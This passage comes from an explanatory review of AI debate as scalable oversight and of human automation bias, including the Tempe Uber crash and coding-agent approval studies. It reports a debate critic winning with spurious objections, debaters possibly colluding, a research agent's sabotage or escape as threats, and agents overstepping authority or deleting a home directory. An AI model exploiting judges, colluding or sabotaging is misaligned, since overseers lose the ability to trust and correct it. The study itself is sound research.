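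Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. After training, developers keep only the policy's first answer from the debate, so a dishonest critic does no harm if it makes that answer better. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But the word limit may cause the judge to miss a subtle error, because explaining one may take more than 150 words.

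The critic also had trouble convincing the judge of correct verdicts. In another experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic either to classify solutions itself or to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The judge's task was also harder than in the theory of debate, where it only has to check one disputed step. In this experiment it had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer.

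Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used easier mathematics problems. The starting model could already solve most of these problems, which they think led the other researchers to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy's accuracy rose in that experiment too, even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable.

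### Does the critic need training?

Training both sides costs more than using a fixed critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, looked for a cheaper way to test whether that training is worth the cost. The group simulated stronger debaters instead of training them. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected the statements that did best with the judge. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per problem and cost about $500.

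On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no further gain. The pattern was similar for proofs written in Lean, a language in which software can check each step. Rebuttals improved accuracy on code and grid puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs.

These results suggest that an untrained critic is enough, whereas the DeepMind researchers concluded that the critic must train along with the policy. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. The difference in method could explain this. Training, unlike selecting among 50 solutions to one problem, can produce a habit that works on every problem, such as imitating the judge's voice. Over many steps, a policy might learn to beat both a fixed judge and a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's main set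 also had only 28 problems, and its judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The group does not consider its results conclusive on whether stronger critics help.

### How wide a gap can debate bridge?

In most of these experiments, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. If one model leads another by 400 points, people should prefer its answer about ten times out of eleven.

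In one experiment, models of different strengths debated 20 questions from a test of common misconceptions over three rounds, with other models as judges. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not mislead judges more often, partly because the honest debater gets stronger too. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

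From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points. The estimate allows for intermediate overseers, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, and counts oversight as successful only if every step works. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate has lost almost all its benefit at this gap. The estimate approaches 50% as the gap widens.

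This is a projection, because the models in the debates spanned only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. They also dated from early 2025 or before and weren't trained to debate. The trend is a reason to expect debate to weaken as the gap grows, but we can't use it to predict where debate would fail for current models.

### Could debate show that a system is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The safety case addresses the risk of sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

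Debate is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low, both in training and afterwards. The judge would be a model that simulates human judgement, so the experiments with AI judges test something close to the proposed system. The argument has four main claims, several of which rest on further assumptions:

| Premise | Do the experiments bear on it? |
|---|---|
| **Claim 1:** Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Partly. In DeepMind's runs, both sides stopped improving, but better strategies may exist |
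| Neither debater is holding back a strategy that would earn more reward | No |
| **Claim 2:** When both play their best, answers are mostly correct | Partly. Debate raised accuracy, but only on tasks with checkable answers |
| Nobody can win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find | Hardly. The experiments did not test for such arguments |
| Small errors in parts of an argument rarely change the conclusion | No |
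| The simulated human judge makes few systematic errors | Yes, and the results are discouraging |
| **Claim 3:** Continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use | Partly. Accuracy held during long training, but on one kind of problem |
| **Claim 4:** The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm | No |

The experiments are most informative about the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones, which DeepMind's policy and critic learned to exploit. A word limit contained the problem for one judge on one kind of task, but nobody yet knows which limits would work on open-ended research. An AI judge that stands in for people must also resemble them, but the AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues responded to debate differently from people.

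The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with hidden flaws, but the experiments above used simpler rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol and studied how its incentives can go wrong, even when the rewards are carefully matched to the theory.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors the agent makes. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as possible. Suppose that sabotage requires 50 harmful actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the reset. With an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 10, well below 50. DeepMind's best policy with a critic still got about a quarter of its problems wrong, and at that rate the expected number of errors would be 250. Those were failures on hard mathematics, not attempts at sabotage, but the safety case does not rely on telling the two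 apart.

As an extra check, the company would use the final paper only if it survived several separate debates. This catches flaws that the judge sometimes misses, but not those it always misses. The AIs might also cooperate instead of competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They hope to begin training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

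Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind more broadly for tending to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas the established practice in safety engineering is to look for hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued retraining. But the sketch examines only one danger in detail and leaves others, such as the agent escaping from the data centre, to separate arguments.

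It also leaves out a second copy of the system, which would advise the company's researchers directly. Buhl and colleagues say this copy needs its own safety case, covering misleading advice, manipulation, and the risk that people's work gets worse because they rely on it too much.

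## Why do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

The AI judges in the debate experiments had no memory of earlier cases. A person who reviews an AI's work every day remembers that most of it was fine, so she may check less. Psychologists have mostly attributed this to the limits of human attention. A rival explanation is that skipping a check is often a sensible use of time, and that reviewers go wrong only when they misjudge how likely an error is or when someone else would suffer the consequences.

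### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, then leaves them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Their main task is to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

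Operators also lose the practice they need to take over. Physical skills fade without use, and operators develop a working knowledge of the plant only by running it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failing automatic system doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual fault that requires more skill than average. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

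If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator also has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem.

### Attention goes to other tasks

Bainbridge argued from cases and other people's studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others.

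After about 20 minutes, participants using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using the one with variable reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference. Competing tasks seem to explain this better than boredom does, since people who only had to watch should have been the most bored.

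In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and wrote that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give an example of a well-informed user. Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

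Rarity itself also makes errors harder to catch. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, partly because someone who almost never finds one gives up the search sooner. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same idea to people who review AI output, and counts the errors that get past them as

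number of outputs × error rate × (1 − chance of detection).

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs a month, 10% of which contain an error, and she detects 90% of the errors. She finds 90 and misses 10. The AI then improves until 1% of its outputs contain an error, but the company doubles the number of outputs and the reviewer now detects half of the errors. She finds 10 and misses 10. The company's records would show detected errors falling from 90 to 10, although she missed as many as before.

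### Silent failures and bad advice

The two forms of automation bias are errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag) and errors of commission (following its wrong advice). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested 80 students for both in another simple flight simulation.

The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes, 100 events required their attention. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave wrong advice on six more. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly, partly worked out from Skitka's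 other figures:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong advice (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, whereas those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong advice, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain these errors, because on average they thought it was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when the true figure was 94%.

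The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If all mistakes were equally serious, an employer would want people to use the aid. It would do more harm than good only if mistakes on those 12 events were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others. That might well be true in an aircraft or a hospital, because machines tend to fail on unusual cases.

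### When is a check worth making?

Nobody redoes a pocket calculator's sums by hand, and few people would call that complacent. From a reviewer's point of view, a check is worth making if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking.

Suppose a bug would create 500 minutes of extra work if it got through, and an engineer can do a 2-minute check that catches it 80% of the time. If one change in 10 contains such a bug, each check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 minutes. If only one in 1,000 does, each check saves an average of 0.4 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes, so she is better off skipping it. Checking breaks even when one change in 200 contains such a bug.

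However, her decision is only as good as her estimate of the error rate. Forty good pull requests in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a run that long would happen about one time in 20 even if 7% of the AI's requests were faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200, she would need a run of about 600, and she would have to be sure that all of them were good. Checking fewer requests also makes her less likely to notice that she should check more. If 10 of 100 requests are faulty and she checks a random half, she will find about five faults and may conclude that only 5% of the 100 are faulty.

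Checking also takes time that people need for other work. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours that examiners have for each application. After these promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Checking everything can also backfire. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

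All this assumes that the reviewer bears the whole loss. If the engineer bears only 1% of it, or 5 minutes, then even when one change in 10 is faulty, a check takes her 2 minutes and saves her only 0.4 on average, though it saves everyone together 40. She has a selfish reason to check only if she bears at least 5% of the loss. An alert, well-informed and rational reviewer could therefore still skip checks that other people badly need.

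A faulty accounting system led the UK Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 of its sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system was not AI, but Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias because people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. The sub-postmasters suffered the consequences, not the officials who had trusted the figures.

### The crash in Tempe

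In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while a camera inside the car filmed the person who was supposed to be supervising it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used the video to measure how much she had been watching the road. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the results alongside data from the car.

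The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself around a fixed 11.2-mile loop. The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had already completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

That night the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. The operator spent 34% of that time, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming the television programme. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final seconds went as follows:

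| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification, and ignores her earlier movement after each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
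| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car covered about 100 metres during that last look down. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber's engineers had left the operator the kind of task that Bainbridge described. They had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal when it began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

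Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber's failure to guard against complacency had contributed to the crash. Uber could have checked the videos of its operators but rarely did.

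Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise still used two. The NTSB considered this the loss of a safeguard. But in a second experiment by Skitka, two-person crews made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Those co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, so the result may not apply to a second operator whose only job is to watch.

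The operator's behaviour looks more like a habit from earlier shifts, or a decision that the drive didn't need her full attention, than a gradual loss of vigilance. She put the phone in the console before the drive started, and the video appears to show her looking at something there and handling it before the car reached a public road. The idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose by not checking fits this better, since watching the road for hours is tedious and most of the harm from a crash would fall on someone outside the car. But it doesn't establish what she believed about the risk.

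### A label for hindsight?

Critics of "complacency" object that investigators use the word after an accident, when they already know that one more look would have helped. The video from the Tempe crash gives this objection some support. The operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. It had no consequences because nobody was crossing. A few months earlier, Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance.

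The best reply is to say how much the operator should have checked, without referring to the accident. The employer's rules are one possible standard. Uber required operators to monitor the road, so by that standard the 26.5-second look was a failure whether or not anyone got hurt. But a rule can demand more than people can do. If Bainbridge is right about the half-hour limit, all operators would count as complacent under a rule that requires four hours of unbroken attention.

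Another standard is how well people do without the machine. In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid faced the same events, so the extra errors of omission among students with it can be attributed to the aid. Those students may still have been right not to check more, if they had better uses for their attention.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate how much people should have checked the automation in a flight simulation. It assigns penalties to the ways they can divide their attention, works out the best strategy, and compares earlier experimental data with it. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it less efficiently, which looks like complacency, except that they became more efficient over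 time. Whether they count as complacent depends on the penalties the researchers assigned, and a larger penalty for missing a failure could change the answer.

The inequality above is a workable standard for reviewers of AI output, provided it counts everyone's losses and not only the reviewer's. The engineer who skips a 2-minute check is complacent if one change in 10 contains the 500-minute bug, but not if only one in 1,000 does. To apply this standard, somebody has to measure the error rate without relying on her reviews.

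### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants stopped missing failures when they had no other tasks, which suggests that the other tasks had been taking up their attention. But a rational person would also check the system less when they had to fly as well, because each check takes time away from flying.

Skitka's results are harder to reconcile with a sensible saving of effort. Students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, so any attention they saved did not go into that task. They also believed that about 18% of the aid's advice was wrong. A glance at the gauges would have exposed every mistake, so checking was worthwhile if a mistake mattered to them at least 5.6 times as much as the effort of a glance (1/0.18). Mistakes may not have mattered that much to them, since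 they were students earning course credit. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility also tended to follow more bad advice (a correlation of 0.66).

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the reviewer's workload, the error rate and the reviewer's own stake in the outcome independently. Tracking people's eyes would also show whether they never looked at the evidence or looked at it without taking it in. Each explanation leads to a different expectation and a different remedy:

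| Why people miss errors | What should help them catch more | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance runs out | Shorter spells of watching | Breaks, or an alarm that does the watching |
| Other tasks take their attention | Fewer tasks at once, even with the same stakes | Protected time for checking |
| Checking doesn't pay | A bigger personal stake, cheaper checks, or better information about the error rate | Rewards for finding errors, and tools that speed up checks |
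| They have lost the skill | Practice, and not extra attention alone | Regular work without the machine |

The remedies can conflict. If people miss errors because they can't stay vigilant, rewarding them for finding errors may only make them feel worse about the ones they miss. Reviewers who don't check because they gain little from it may use the time set aside for checking to do something else.

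In Skitka's second experiment, some students were told that they could check the aid's advice, some were told that they must, and some were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every piece of advice. Neither the order to check nor the on-screen reminder had a significant effect. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of times they followed bad advice from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. It did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. Students could catch those events only if they were already watching, since there was no advice to check.

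## How often do human reviewers miss the mistakes of current AI systems?

The students in Skitka's flight simulation used an aid that failed on 12 of 100 events. AI coding agents now ask people to approve long series of actions, almost all of them harmless. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse the rare harmful one.

### One dangerous command among many

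Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with it in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

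Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to block risky actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from the figures that Anthropic gives:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

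The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers mostly missed what the check missed. The announcement doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw, so a few unusually deceptive ones could explain this overlap.

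Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with a run of harmless prompts making people complacent. But testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on, so complacency that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts.

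They also had little to lose, because the environment contained none of their own work. A developer whose own database is at risk might do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in its announcement that it was replacing the prompts with the automated check. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

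### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action. The company sees this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably safe.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users never refuse a safe one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%, so the two would look almost identical in the company's records. The actual approval rate is lower than both, probably because users also refuse harmless actions they don't want. To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment.

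Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything it proposes. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users may care more about the direction of the work than about a single command. But plans may also need changing more often than commands need blocking, and a user who rejects a plan because she wants a different feature hasn't detected a danger.

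The 97% also leaves out requests that users never see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

### What developers say they check

An engineer who reads every line of an agent's pull request may still know little about the commands the agent ran while writing it. Some of those commands can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

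Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about internet access and connected tools, where the figure was 36%.

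Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These results don't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless, because those who rely most on agents may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to review.

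These are people's own accounts, and someone who approves an action without close review has not necessarily missed a dangerous one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that people adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they have. So some light checking is deliberate, and it may be sensible if the agent is working on a disposable copy. But the paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority had a person's explicit approval.

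Even reviewers who read closely may miss an agent's mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them. In one of its examples, an agent asks to run a routine command that builds a program. If the program includes a malicious component, the build can read the user's private login key, but the prompt shows only the routine command. In a real case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. An alert reviewer could have prevented this, but only by noticing how the command treated a single character. These reports can't show how often reviewers fail, because people rarely publish the cases in which they stopped an agent in time.

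### Did they not look, or not understand?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps to separate inattention from lack of understanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as an example of automation bias. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Each worker saw ten tables from the reports, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was right. Four of the last seven suggestions were wrong.

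Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which emissions to count, even though the rules were on the same screen. In one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and 79% of workers got it wrong. If workers had approved everything without looking, they would have missed all kinds of error equally often, so most of the misses on the harder tables look like failures to understand the task.

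The *International AI Safety Report* emphasises that people corrected fewer errors when this took extra effort, because they had to type in the right figure as well as mark the suggestion wrong. But these workers also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other workers (68% against 66%), though a regression that adjusted for other factors found no difference.

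Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more errors than those who viewed AI and automation favourably, but they also rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but more than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured scepticism. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the same scepticism could do more harm than good.

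A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been trying hard. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, but three correct suggestions is a much shorter run than a developer sees in a normal week.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Wrong suggestions also affect radiologists, who have the training that the online workers lacked. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The researchers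 did not compare these results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so we don't know how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway.

A smaller experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham does include that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from July 2026, gives the main results. Ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, readers detected a median of 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked slightly less intently at these cases when they had the tool.

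False alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something, readers gave the right verdict more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). Each mark came with a score for how suspicious the area was, and low scores may have reassured the readers. Skitka's students, by contrast, followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong advice.

A clinic using the tool could still find as many cancers overall, despite the fall of 32 percentage points in detection of those the tool missed. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test. If it missed 10 of every 100 in practice, and readers reacted in the same way, they would detect about 3.2 fewer of those 10. The tool would offset that loss if it raised detection of the other 90 by about 3.6 percentage points.

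Doctors who use language models can be misled as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a model's advice. Those whose advice included errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no errors, who scored 84.9%. Some of this gap may come from correct advice helping the second group rather than wrong advice harming the first, since physicians who ignored the model completely might also have scored below 84.9%.

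*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that measured the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice, while correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

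Physicians with access to the model could therefore have done much better by copying its answers. Some may have trusted their own judgement too much, and others may have asked the model poor questions or not known how to use the replies. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later trials that found larger benefits, including when physicians received training in using AI.

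Other studies have found little automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that didn't. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used experts on tasks that resembled their real work and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants in the studies that found bias had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

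That criticism applies well to the 1,053 testers, who were working on someone else's code in a test environment. It applies less well to the mammography experiments, in which trained readers did a familiar task and still missed many more cancers when the tool missed them. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers either, and the tool was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

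### What makes reviewers miss more?

The experiments give very different answers to how often people let an AI's mistake through:

| Experiment | The AI's mistake | Missed with AI | Missed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, online workers | Confused digits | 18% | Not measured |
| Beck and colleagues, online workers | Figure that broke the rules | 69% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced readers | Wrong classification | About 55% | Not measured |
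| Chen's team, mammography readers | Cancer left unmarked | 61% | 29% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Dangerous command | 86% | Does not apply |

Only Chen's experiment shows how many of the misses the AI caused. In the others, some reviewers would have made the same mistake alone.

Miss rates probably vary in large part because some mistakes are harder to see than others. The same workers caught most of the confused digits but missed most of the errors they had to apply a rule to spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern in medicine, where people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a doctor must search the whole image to find a cancer that the tool didn't mark.

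Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes, but they still miss some. The most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Such tools can therefore help junior doctors the most, but can also mislead them most easily.

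The evidence that personal stakes matter is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that seem to affect automation bias. But the small bonus in the emissions experiment made no difference, perhaps because a bonus can't help people who don't understand the rules.

Rarity may matter here too. The dangerous command was one prompt among dozens, whereas between 30% and 57% of the suggestions or cancers in the other experiments in the table involved an AI error. The tasks and people differed too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of rarity, but it does suggest that experiments with many errors could underestimate the share of errors people miss when an AI is almost always right.

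### Do people get worse at working without AI?

A reviewer can also lose the ability to find what the AI misses. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancerous. AI tools can mark these growths on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when the tool was off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The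 fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The timing makes the result hard to interpret. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

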